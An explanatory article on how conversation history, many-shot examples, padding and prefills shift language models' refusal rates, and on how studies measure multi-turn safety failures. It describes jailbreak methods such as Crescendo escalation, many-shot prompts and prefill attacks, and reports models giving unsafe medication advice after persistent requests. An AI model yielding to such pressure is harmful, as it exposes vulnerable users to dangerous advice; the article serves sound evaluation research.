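# How conversation history and context length change the safety behaviour of language models

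## What stands in front of a request, and how it can change the answer

Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Developers train this behaviour into the underlying language models, and most safety tests check it by sending one harmful request and looking at the one reply. In ordinary use, the same request may follow an hour of conversation or a long document, and the model may then answer it even though it would have refused the request alone. Researchers measure this effect by keeping one message the same and changing the text around it. The request is the message whose answer they judge, and the history is everything else in the model's input.

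### What a chat model receives

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, adds one to the text, and repeats. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that, in a chat, software converts the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers that show where each message starts and who sent it, and the model continues that sequence.

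The sequence usually starts with a system prompt, in which the operator of the service describes how the model should behave. Earlier user messages and replies follow in order, then the request, and then, for most models, a marker that starts the reply. Any documents and tool outputs are part of the same sequence. A developer can also write the first words of the reply, called a prefill, and the model continues from there.

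All of this has to fit into the context window, the text that a model can draw on when it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens, or about 3.5 million characters, for most of the company's recent models. Each turn (a user message and the model's reply) adds to the total, because the input for a new reply contains all the earlier turns. But the model's input can differ from what the user sees on the screen. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages when space runs out, and a service may replace early parts of a conversation with a summary. Reasoning text from earlier turns also stays in the input for some Claude models, while the service removes it for others.

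### Holding the request fixed

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the request asks. Write q for the request and h for the history. The effect of the history is then

Δ(h, q) = P(refuse | h, q) − P(refuse | q),

the change in the probability of a refusal when h is present and q stays the same word for word. If Δ is negative, the history makes the model more likely to answer. If it is positive, the model refuses more.

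A calculation in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, makes clear where the history enters. It starts from a fixed set of typical refusals, works out how likely the model is to write each one, and adds up the results. The probability of one such refusal y, given an input x, is a product over its T tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

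If we replace x with (h, q), every factor depends on the history h as well as the request q. A paragraph ten thousand tokens before the request can in principle change the probability of the first word of the reply. Researchers who work with commercial models usually estimate P(refuse) by collecting responses and counting the refusals.

Two recent experiments follow this design closely, though both report compliance, the share of responses that do what the request asks. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models 60 questions, each requesting an unflattering opinion about a class of institutions. In one condition, the conversation contained only the question and a system prompt that stayed the same throughout. In another, the question followed a larger version of the same request, written so that the model would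 refuse it. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after the larger request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real questions from a computer security forum. On 50 ambiguous questions, across eight models, compliance was 75.3% with no history. It fell to 57.8% after a fabricated history in which the assistant had twice refused the same question, and rose to 81.0% after one in which it had twice accepted. The models were reacting to refusals they had never made, which matters when interpreting the result. None of these figures comes from plainly dangerous requests, but they show that a history can make compliance either more or less likely.

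### One request with four histories

Suppose a user asks what dose of a prescription sedative to take and gives no sign that a doctor has prescribed it. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) included medication dosing in their tests because they thought a model should normally refer such questions to a health professional. If the question comes with no earlier conversation, it takes up perhaps twenty tokens, and the model has little else to go on.

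If the same question comes at turn six of a conversation, five user messages and five replies come before it. Salmani and Lewis number messages from zero, so in their scheme the question is at depth 10 and its answer at depth 11. The history contains whatever the user has disclosed and the model's own earlier replies, which may include a firm refusal or a partial concession. If the user has been asking for the dose all along, this is also their sixth attempt to get it. In Salmani and Lewis's tests, where a second language model played a persistent user, the share of safe responses fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth.

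The question can also come after 100 examples, which researchers call shots. A single message contains 100 dosing questions, each with a direct answer, followed by the user's own question. There are no earlier turns in which the model could have refused or conceded anything. But the model continues text, and the examples set a pattern in which an answer follows each question of this type.

Another kind of history is padding, text that lengthens the input and adds nothing to the request. An example is 50,000 tokens of fiction, none of it about medicine. That is about 175,000 characters, the length of a short novel. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks with fiction, random tokens, encyclopedia articles on the subject of the task, and descriptions of other tasks. They placed the padding before the task in some runs and after it in others, so a history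 does not always come before the request.

A prefill always comes after the request. In the product above, the dose question may be the only message, but someone has already written the opening of a reply that accepts it. The model no longer chooses the first tokens, and a refusal would have to begin in the middle of an answer. This may matter a great deal, because safety training changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens, according to research that *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises. Hugging Face notes that on some reasoning models, starting the visible answer also closes the block in which the model would otherwise have reasoned first. Prefills have everyday uses too, and in 2025 Anthropic recommended them for controlling the format of an answer. Anyone who runs an open model can still write one, but Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept them, according to the software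 company Agno's release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

The four kinds overlap in practice. A conversation of 50 turns is also a long text, and 100 examples can fill 10,000 tokens. An experiment that adds examples therefore adds length too, and researchers can separate the two effects by including a control of equal length without the examples.

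### Why safety training may not carry over

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, selected data. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several answers to a prompt and the training favours answers like the higher-ranked ones. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or answer them with care. Salmani and Lewis point out that most safety training uses short, single-prompt examples and feedback on isolated responses.

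Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model saw in training and the inputs it meets afterwards. Behaviour that holds on the training inputs may fail on the later ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured such a shift in the topics of requests. Malware and cyberattacks accounted for 2.1% of the safety-training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. The paper also tested how well a classifier could tell the two sets apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The classifier scored between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the test set, compared with 0.503 when it had to tell apart two halves of the training data.

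Conversation history could change a model's answer even when the request itself is familiar from training. The training data may well contain questions about sedative doses, but it is much less likely to contain one asked at turn forty or after the text of a novel. A ten-token prefill is hardly long enough for length to matter, so the unfamiliar part would be the way the reply begins. This explanation for why safety training weakens is a hypothesis, and later sections test it against the evidence.

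After cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. In its example, a model points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI included no measurements in that statement. Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it put the reliability of its latest models above 95% in a set of difficult long conversations. Both are the company's accounts of its own product, though the first deserves some weight because it is an admission against interest. In July 2026, OpenAI also wrote that test conditions never perfectly match actual use, when describing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed in an internal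 model that works on its own for very long periods.

A weakness of the hypothesis is that it doesn't predict which way refusals will change. An unfamiliar input could make a model refuse more, refuse less, or simply fail. Hadeliya and colleagues found all three. With 200,000 tokens of random padding, the refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to about 40%, while that of Grok 4 Fast fell from near 80%. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the added refusals. A rival explanation is that the content of the history changes the model's behaviour and its length matters little. A model that has already given in once may keep doing so. Salmani and Lewis decline to attribute the fall in safety to length alone, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier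 replies all grew together in their conversations.

### When the history becomes part of the request

Comparing answers with and without a history makes sense only if the request means the same thing in both cases. The dose question keeps its meaning when it follows an unrelated novel, but not when the user wrote four messages earlier that they wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something very different after signs of distress, and the company trains its models to respond to that meaning. In such cases, the developer wants a positive Δ. An earlier message can also make a request less concerning, for example by showing that the person asking is a nurse checking a chart.

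Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied an extreme case, in which the final question is neutral and the harmful aim emerges only from information spread across a long context. The models generally refused when the context stated the aim outright, but much less often when they had to infer it. P(refuse | q) is not a useful baseline here, because the final question alone contains nothing to refuse.

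One way to draw the line is to ask whether someone who read only the final message would judge it the same way as someone who read everything. If they would disagree, the experiment measures whether a model recognises a harmful aim, rather than whether padding or a prefill weakens a refusal the model would otherwise have given. Conversations that escalate step by step are borderline cases, because each message depends on the ones before it.

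### Refusals, safe responses and successful attacks

Studies of histories report three basic rates. The refusal rate is the share of responses that decline the request. The safe-response rate is the share of responses that a judge labels safe, where the judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, according to a judge. Three possible responses to the dose question show how these rates can differ.

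| Response | Refusal | Safe | Request fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and sends the user to a pharmacist | yes | yes | no |
| Describes in general terms how doctors choose a dose, with no figures | no | yes | no |
| Gives a dose and a schedule | no | no | yes |

Over these three responses, the refusal rate is 33%, the safe-response rate 67% and the attack success rate 33%. If a longer history made the first response the same as the second, the refusal rate would drop to zero and the other two rates would not change. A study that reported only the refusal rate would make the model look much less safe when it was not.

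Responses between refusal and full compliance have become more common by design. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers and safe redirections where an older model would have refused. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a refusal rate next to its safety scores to separate outputs that are safe because the model refused from outputs that comply harmlessly. Yang and colleagues sort outcomes into refusal, bounded help, full compliance and a block by the provider, in which case the model has written nothing. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) counts empty replies as safe, but includes them in its refusal rate only if they match a list of refusal keywords.

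Such lists are crude. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) follows earlier work in treating a response as a refusal if it contains any of several dozen phrases, including "never" and "is not". A reply that gave the sedative dose and warned never to take it with alcohol would count as a refusal. The harmless middle response would count as a successful attack if it contained none of the phrases.

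Papers measure "attack success rate" in different ways. *SafeStart* (2026) counts every response that a safety classifier labels harmful, so the rate is 100% minus the safe-response rate. Fu and colleagues count only responses that receive the top score of five for fulfilling the harmful aim, so a vague but unsafe answer would raise the first rate but not the second. The choice of judge can change the rate more than the effect under study does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 requests 100 times, and three automated procedures gave attack success rates of 100%, 80% and 50% for the same outputs. The researchers' own reading gave about 42%.

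## How studies measure a history and its effect

Researchers who study histories have to report how much text accompanied the request and how the model's answers changed. They measure both in different ways, so two papers that report results "after ten turns" may have tested quite different things.

### Units for the size of a history

Salmani and Lewis number messages from zero, so the reply in turn k has depth 2k − 1. Depth 11 is the sixth reply, and depth 101, where their longest conversations end, is the fifty-first. Their paper describes these conversations as 11 and 101 turns long, but by the count used here they have 6 and 51 turns.

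The number of turns in a conversation is a poor measure of how much text it contains. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight models the same three-turn medical conversations. The median reply was 149 words long for Grok 4.3 and 577 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the third question, the history contained roughly 300 words of replies with Grok and 1,150 with Gemini.

A high success rate after ten "turns" need not involve any conversation history, because an attack may start a new conversation at every turn. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for automated safety tests, allowed each attack strategy ten turns. A strategy that starts a new conversation at every attempt obtained full compliance in 74.8% of runs, compared with 28.5% for one that escalates within a single conversation. The two strategies also word their requests differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect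 of a history.

Shot counts usually rise in powers of two, which spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale. Researchers have fitted power laws to the effect of shots, and a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. But a shot has no standard length. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 examples, with each set filling a 128K-token context. If 128K means 131,072 tokens, the shots in these sets averaged 1,024, 256 and 64 tokens respectively.

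If a short shot is 64 tokens and a long one is 1,024, 100 short shots take up 6,400 tokens and 100 long ones take up 102,400. An experiment that compares them holds the number of shots constant and multiplies the length of the context by sixteen. If the researchers fix the total length instead, the number of shots changes by the same factor. Kim and colleagues found that attack success followed the length of the context more closely than the number of shots, which they could have found only by fixing the length.

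Researchers measure padding in tokens, but the position of the request also matters. A 20-token request with 50,000 tokens of padding can start at token 1 or token 50,001, with the same total input length. The same text can also have different token counts in different models, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. Researchers also measure prefill depth, the length of a prefill, in tokens, but prefills are much shorter than padding.

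### Ways of producing a history

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversations with language models, distinguishes static tests from interactive ones. Researchers fix the whole conversation in advance in a static test, while in an interactive test the model's replies affect the later messages. Safety studies use both kinds, and some fix only part of the conversation.

In TAF-MED, every model receives the same three scripted user messages in the same order and sees its own earlier replies. No model therefore faces a more persuasive user than another, but the scripted user can't react and may ask for something the model has just provided. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises pre-written user messages for producing unnatural and shallow conversations. The histories also differ between models because each contains that model's own first reply. Jamil and Schmitt acknowledge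 that giving all the models the same safe first reply would better isolate the effect of the follow-up questions.

A simulated user can react to the model's replies. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same user model, instructions and settings for every model under test, but the simulated user's messages depend on the replies it gets. A model that refuses firmly will face different follow-ups from one that hesitates. This is closer to how people behave, but it means that the failure rates of two models no longer come from the same questions. In Salmani and Lewis's experiments, a second copy of the model under test played the user, so the simulator also changed from model to model. Their design can show how one model's safety changes with conversation depth, but it is less suitable for ranking models.

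In a test by Wang and colleagues on 50 requests, replacing GPT-4o with a DeepSeek model as the simulated user raised the escalating strategy's average attack success rate against the same six models from 25% to 69%. An attack success rate measured with a simulated user therefore depends on both the simulator and the model under test, and a weak simulator can make the model under test look safe.

Simulators can also fail outright. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write the hostile user's messages, and so fine-tuned a Llama model to write them instead. In trial conversations of more than about 15 turns, this model gradually stopped pursuing the attack and began thanking the other model for its "thoughtful insights". Even after Owiredu-Ashley changed its instructions and limited conversations to ten turns, it refused three times to write a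 message. All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore faced fewer attacks than the other models.

Simulated users may also differ from real ones. According to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), researchers often check only that a simulator gives benchmark results similar to those from real conversations, and seldom check whether the conversations themselves look real. As a partial check of this kind, five experts rated six candidate simulators for realism before ImpactBench's main tests, without knowing which model was which. In the same benchmark, adding typing errors to the user's messages changed the rate of detected failures by 1.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

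Researchers can also replay one model's conversation to another model. *TurnFlow* (2026), which tests how well models keep track of what a user has told them, did this in two ways. One transferred only the user's messages, and the other transferred the whole conversation and scored only the final reply. In both, the scores depended heavily on which model had produced the original conversation, rising in some cases and falling in others. Scores were 7.0 points higher when the user's messages followed a fixed template than when the user reacted to the model's replies, apparently because the template stated the facts more plainly. These scores measure ability rather than safety, but a replayed refusal or concession could affect a new model in the same way.

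Replaying a conversation is most useful when researchers change one thing in it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) studied why models do worse when a user gives them a task in pieces over several turns. It replayed finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but altering the model's earlier replies, in one variant a single reply at a time. A control of matching length separated the effect of the replies' content from the effect of their length. The method measures only the direct effect of a change, because the user's messages stay the same even if a real user would have reacted to the altered reply.

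Finally, researchers can invent the model's replies. The examples in a many-shot prompt are usually invented, as were the refusals that Yang and colleagues placed before security questions. This lets researchers choose exactly what the model appears to have done. But the model may imitate invented replies more closely than its own. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of models that operate software, warns that supplying correct replies as history can artificially improve performance at later turns, because the model learns from them as examples. In a safety test, invented refusals could make a model look more cautious than it would be after its own replies.

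| History | Same for every model | Differs between models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The user's messages | The model's earlier replies |
| Simulated user | Usually the simulator, its goal and its instructions | The user's later messages and the model's replies |
| Replay of a whole conversation | Everything before the final reply | Only the final reply |
| Invented replies | Everything before the final reply | Only the final reply |

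### Failure rates for whole conversations

Researchers can count failures in a conversation of several turns per reply or per conversation, and Jamil and Schmitt report both. They tested eight models on each of 500 scenarios that two physicians had reviewed, which produced 4,000 conversations and 12,000 replies. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication. The next two messages pursue the same aim, for example by asking what doctors normally prescribe.

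GPT-4o labelled the replies. A reply counts as unsafe if it recommends a drug, a dose, a substitute or a way to obtain one, even if it also tells the user to see a doctor. A middle label covers replies that disclose relevant drug information without recommending any of these.

The per-turn rate is the share of all replies at a given turn that are unsafe. It was 26.4% at turn one, 63.0% at turn two and 53.1% at turn three. The rate fell at turn three partly because 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one. A user who was given the dose in an earlier reply still has it after a safe one, so the final-turn rate alone would understate exposure to unsafe advice.

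The any-turn failure rate avoids this problem by counting every conversation with at least one unsafe reply. It was 71.6%, or 2,864 conversations. The collapse rate is the share of conversations with a safe first reply that later became unsafe. It was 61.4%, or 1,789 of 2,915 conversations, and 1,565 of the collapses happened at turn two. The 2,864 failures include these 1,789 collapses, 1,054 conversations that were unsafe from the first reply, and 21 that became unsafe after a first reply with the middle label.

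None of these rates measures Δ, the effect of the history on a fixed request defined in the previous section, because the second question differs from the first and Jamil and Schmitt did not ask it on its own. After a safe first reply, 79.9% of second replies were unsafe when the user mentioned treatment that someone with similar symptoms had received, but only 21.5% were when the user asked what to get from a pharmacy. Part of the rise from turn one to turn two may therefore come from the change of question. Some follow-ups, such as a question about usual treatment, would have no useful baseline anyway, because only the earlier plan to self-treat makes them risky.

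The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's simpler approach. The developer labels the response at each turn and, for harmful requests, accepts only refusals and replies that help with a different, safer goal. It then averages the results over all turns. This average can be the same for a model that fails once in every conversation and one that fails repeatedly in a few.

### Rankings at the first turn and afterwards

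A single-turn safety test corresponds to the first column of figures below, which come from Jamil and Schmitt.

| Model | Unsafe at turn one (%) | Unsafe at any turn (%) | Collapse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8 | 35.6 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2 | 49.0 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 | 58.8 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8 | 86.6 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
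| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8 | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0 | 90.6 | 79.5 |

The models' ranking at turn one partly predicted their ranking by how often they collapsed. The four best models kept their places, and the rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did better at turn one than GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, but collapsed more often.

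The sizes of the gaps between models were much less predictable from first-turn results. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were almost level at turn one, but their collapse rates differed by 19 percentage points. Gemini's first replies were unsafe less often than average, but it collapsed in 355 of 369 conversations. In this test, first-turn results were enough to identify the best model, but not to tell how far behind the others were.

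Collapse rates can also mislead when used to rank models. Each model's rate covers only the conversations it began safely, which numbered 418 for Grok and 219 for Llama. Llama's rate therefore excludes more than half of the scenarios, probably the hardest ones for it, because it had already failed in them. Failing earlier can lower a model's collapse rate, so Jamil and Schmitt recommend reading the rate together with the other two.

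### What independent failures would look like

Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. If failures at different turns were independent, like separate throws of a die, the chance of at least one failure in T turns would be

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T),

where p_t is the per-turn rate. For TAF-MED, this gives

1 − 0.736 × 0.370 × 0.469 ≈ 0.87.

Of the 4,000 conversations, 71.6% contained at least one unsafe reply and 28.4% contained none. If failures were independent, only about 13% would have contained none, so the failures must cluster in some of the conversations. In 819 conversations, every reply was unsafe.

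Part of the clustering comes from differences between models. The same calculation for each model separately gives predictions from 44% for Grok to 99% for Gemini, with an average of about 82%. Differences between models therefore account for roughly 5 or 6 of the 16 points between prediction and observation. The other 10 points come from clustering within models, perhaps because some requests are harder to handle safely. There is some evidence for this, since the any-turn failure rate was 58.2% for fever in infants and 82.2% for complicated sexually transmitted infections.

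An unsafe reply may also make the next reply more likely to be unsafe. Second replies were unsafe 88.8% of the time after an unsafe first reply, compared with 53.7% after a safe one. But the same pattern would appear if hard requests made both replies more likely to be unsafe, even if the first reply had no effect on the second. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the request the same and replace the first reply, as *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* does.

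Even without independence, the per-turn rates limit the any-turn rate. It can't be lower than the highest per-turn rate or higher than their sum. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models for safety in conversations, uses the upper limit. In TAF-MED, the sum is over 100%, so only the lower limit of 63.0% is useful. The observed any-turn rate of 71.6% is close to that limit.

The limits are more informative when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 1% of replies at every turn of a 51-turn conversation. The any-turn rate, the share of conversations with at least one failure, could be as low as 1% if the same conversations fail at every turn, or as high as 51% if no conversation fails twice. If failures at different turns are independent, it is about 40%. When a developer publishes only the 1% figure, readers can't tell where in this range the any-turn rate falls.

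The formula becomes exact when each p_t is replaced with the hazard, the chance of a first failure at turn t among conversations that have not yet failed. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses hazards to study when models abandon correct answers under pressure. In TAF-MED, the hazard was 26.4% at turn one and 53.8% at turn two. Of the 1,361 conversations that had not failed before turn three, 225 failed at that turn, a hazard of 16.5%. Entering these three hazards into the formula gives the observed 71.6%.

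Over half of all third replies were unsafe, but a conversation with no unsafe reply in its first two turns had only a one-in-six chance of producing one at the third. The per-turn rate therefore overstates the risk of the last question for conversations that had been safe until then.

### When judges disagree

All these statistics depend on someone's decision about which replies are unsafe. Two physicians independently labelled 400 of the TAF-MED conversations and agreed on 92.2% of replies before they discussed the rest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.858. Most of their disagreements involved the middle label. GPT-4o agreed with their final labels on 94.3% of replies but missed some failures. Its labels gave a collapse rate of 54.7% for the 400 conversations, compared with 60.1% from the physicians' labels. Counting replies with the middle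 label as failures would raise the collapse rate for the full set from 61.4% to 70.7%, but many conversations collapse either way.

ADVERSA studied disagreement between judges as part of its experiment. The simulated user made five harmful requests to each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in conversations of up to ten turns. The same three models then scored every reply from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They disagreed mainly about whether a reply was a 1 or a 2, both of which are refusals. In all four successful attacks, all three gave a score of at least 4. Disagreement of this sort would make a measure of how firmly models refuse less reliable, but it would not change the attack success rate. Owiredu-Ashley adds that a single judge would still have given the wrong verdict in several other turns, so the problem was not confined to refusals.

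The experiment had only 15 conversations, one for each pair of request and model. Four attacks succeeded, a success rate of 26.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 55%. In every conversation, one judge scored its own reply, and the sample is too small to tell whether that made a difference.

A judge's verdict can also depend on how much of the conversation it sees. ADVERSA's judges saw the harmful aim and the current reply but no earlier messages, and MUSE's judge also assessed replies in isolation. Suppose a user proposes a sedative dose and the model answers, "Yes, that amount is fine." The reply contains no dose, so a judge needs the user's message to know what the model has approved. GPT-4o, the judge for TAF-MED, saw the whole conversation up to each reply.

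In MUSE, human annotators had trouble separating partial from full compliance, with a kappa of 0.56 on 50 replies that two people had labelled. The choice of automated judge also affected the results. GPT-4o found full compliance in 12.1% of 190 replies, and GPT-5.2 found it in 4.7% of the same replies. The first version of the paper used GPT-4o as the judge and reported success rates of 90–98% for the escalating strategy, depending on the model. The revised version used GPT-5.2 and reported 28.5% overall. It also included four times as many requests and a newer Claude model, so the change of judge can't account for the whole drop, but the first version's figures should no longer count as evidence of how often models comply.

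Judges that agree on single replies may not agree on conversations. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with WildGuard, a safety classifier from a different family of models. The two agreed on 98.3% of replies to direct requests (kappa 0.65) but on 62.1% of replies from longer attacks (kappa 0.28). Part of the drop occurred because almost all the direct requests led to clear refusals. The disputed replies were mostly partial answers in fictional or role-play settings, which are more common in long conversations.

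### Counting the turns before a failure

Some studies report the average number of turns an attack needed to succeed. This average usually covers only successful attacks, which can mislead. Suppose an attack succeeds in 40 of 100 conversations, 20 at turn two and 20 at turn eight, for a mean of five turns. If a new safeguard prevents all the successes at turn eight, the mean drops to two and the attack appears faster, although it succeeds half as often and no sooner than before in any conversation.

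Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with a variant of the escalating strategy that switches between text, images and audio between messages. Among successful runs, the variant reached full compliance in fewer turns against all six models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the mean fell from 5.8 turns to 4.5. In the first version of their paper, they had concluded from a similar pattern that switching speeds up attacks. But in the revised tests the variant also succeeded less often, in 24.0% of runs compared with 28.5% without switching. After taking all runs into account, they concluded in the revised version that switching changed neither the probability nor the speed of success.

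Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as death, includes the conversations that never fail. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to ten-turn conversations with models that read both text and images. The first unsafe reply is the event. A conversation that is still safe at turn ten is censored, meaning that its failure time is unknown but must be later than turn ten. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still safe after turn t is

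S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − d_t/n_t),

where n_i is the number of conversations still at risk just before turn i and d_i the number that fail at that turn. Each fraction d_i/n_i is an estimate of the hazard. The method can also handle conversations that end early, for example because the simulated user stops writing, as long as the reason for stopping is unrelated to the risk of failure.

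ADVERSA's average of 1.25 turns to a successful attack covers only the four conversations in which an attack succeeded, three at turn one and one at turn two. The other eleven reached the ten-turn limit without a success. Across all 15, the share of conversations with no successful attack was 80% after turn one and 73% from turn two through turn ten. Because fewer than half of the conversations failed, the experiment gives no median time to failure.

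## Conversations in which the user persists or escalates

Most conversations in ADVERSA reached the ten-turn limit without a successful attack, so the experiment can't show how the models would have behaved in later turns. Other researchers have followed conversations for longer, or compared simulated users who keep pressing a refused request with those who begin with something harmless and work towards a harmful request.

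### Persistence and escalation

A persistent user has the same aim in every message. In the sedative example, the user asks for a dose, gets a refusal and asks again, perhaps with a complaint or a new reason. The first message already contains the request, so the first reply shows how the model handles it without any history.

An escalating user starts with an innocuous question and moves towards the harmful request in small steps. They might first ask how sedatives work, then how doctors choose a dose, and finally how much they should take themselves. Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan named this pattern Crescendo in April 2024 and showed that it could lead models to answer requests they otherwise refused. According to Salmani and Lewis, the automated version succeeds on most tasks in fewer than five turns. These attacks generally stop once they succeed, so they provide little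 evidence about later turns.

The two patterns need different baselines. Write S(q) for the safe-response rate when the model receives message q alone, and S(q | h) for the rate when q follows the history h. In a conversation that opens with q₁ and ends with q_k, the fall from the first reply to the last is

S(q₁) − S(q_k | h) = [S(q₁) − S(q_k)] + [S(q_k) − S(q_k | h)].

The first bracket is the effect of asking a different question, and the second is the effect of the history. Suppose a model responds safely to a harmless opening 98% of the time, to the final request alone 70% of the time, and to the same request at the end of the conversation 50% of the time. Of the 48-point fall, 28 points come from the change of question and 20 from the history. The first bracket is zero if a persistent user repeats the request word for word. If they reword it, the bracket may be small, but researchers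 can't assume it is zero.

### Safe responses over 51 turns

In September 2026, Salmani and Lewis published a test of persistence that ran far longer than most. They used three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation began with one of two harmful prompts, one asking for specialised medical advice, such as a dose or a treatment, and the other for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing that aim. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

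A single conversation shows only one of the many courses it could have taken, so for short conversations Salmani and Lewis built complete trees. The model wrote two replies to the opening prompt, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and this continued to depth 11. Each tree contained 2¹¹ = 2,048 different conversations of six turns. They built ten trees for every pair of model and prompt, each from a different random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices as it writes.

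A complete tree to depth 101 would have more than 10³⁰ branches, so for long conversations they let each side write one message at a time until that depth, which is the fifty-first reply. They ran 2,500 such conversations for each pair of model and prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Safe at first reply (%) | Safe at sixth reply (%) | Safe at fifty-first reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
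| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The safe-response rate fell in all six cases, even though the simulated user just kept trying and used no special attack technique. These rates are per reply, so 85% or more of Gemma's long medical conversations contained at least one unsafe reply.

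Most of the decline came early, starting at depth 3 or 4, around the second reply. The rates dropped by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first and sixth replies (8 to 11 points per turn), then by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45 turns (roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points per turn). A six-turn test would have captured at least two-thirds of the total decline.

A curve of this shape can arise even if the chance of a failure never changes. Suppose that at every turn, 16% of the conversations whose last reply was safe become unsafe, and 6% of those whose last reply was unsafe become safe again. If s_t is the safe share at reply t, then

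s_{t+1} = 0.84 s_t + 0.06 (1 − s_t).

The safe share starts at 90%, falls to 45% by the sixth reply and stays near 27% from about the twentieth. These figures are close to GPT-OSS-20B's results on the medical prompt. The calculation is only an illustration, and it doesn't reproduce the further decline that Salmani and Lewis saw near the end of some long conversations. They recommend that future tests record the time to the first unsafe response and how often a model recovers after a partial concession. These records would show whether conversations switch between safe and unsafe, as in this calculation, or stay unsafe after the first failure.

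### How far the decline can be trusted

The first-reply rates come from only 20 replies for each pair of model and prompt, two from each of ten trees. Gemma's 85% on the medical prompt is 17 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 97%. There are far more replies at depth 11 (the sixth reply), but they are not independent, because half of those in each tree descend from the same first reply. The decline is too large to be an accident of the small first sample, because in all six cases the lower end of the interval for the first reply is above the rate at the sixth.

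The experiment used only two prompts, so it can't show how common such a decline is across harmful requests. Salmani and Lewis say they chose depth over breadth and call their results a proof of concept. The models are also modest in size, and none is a leading commercial system.

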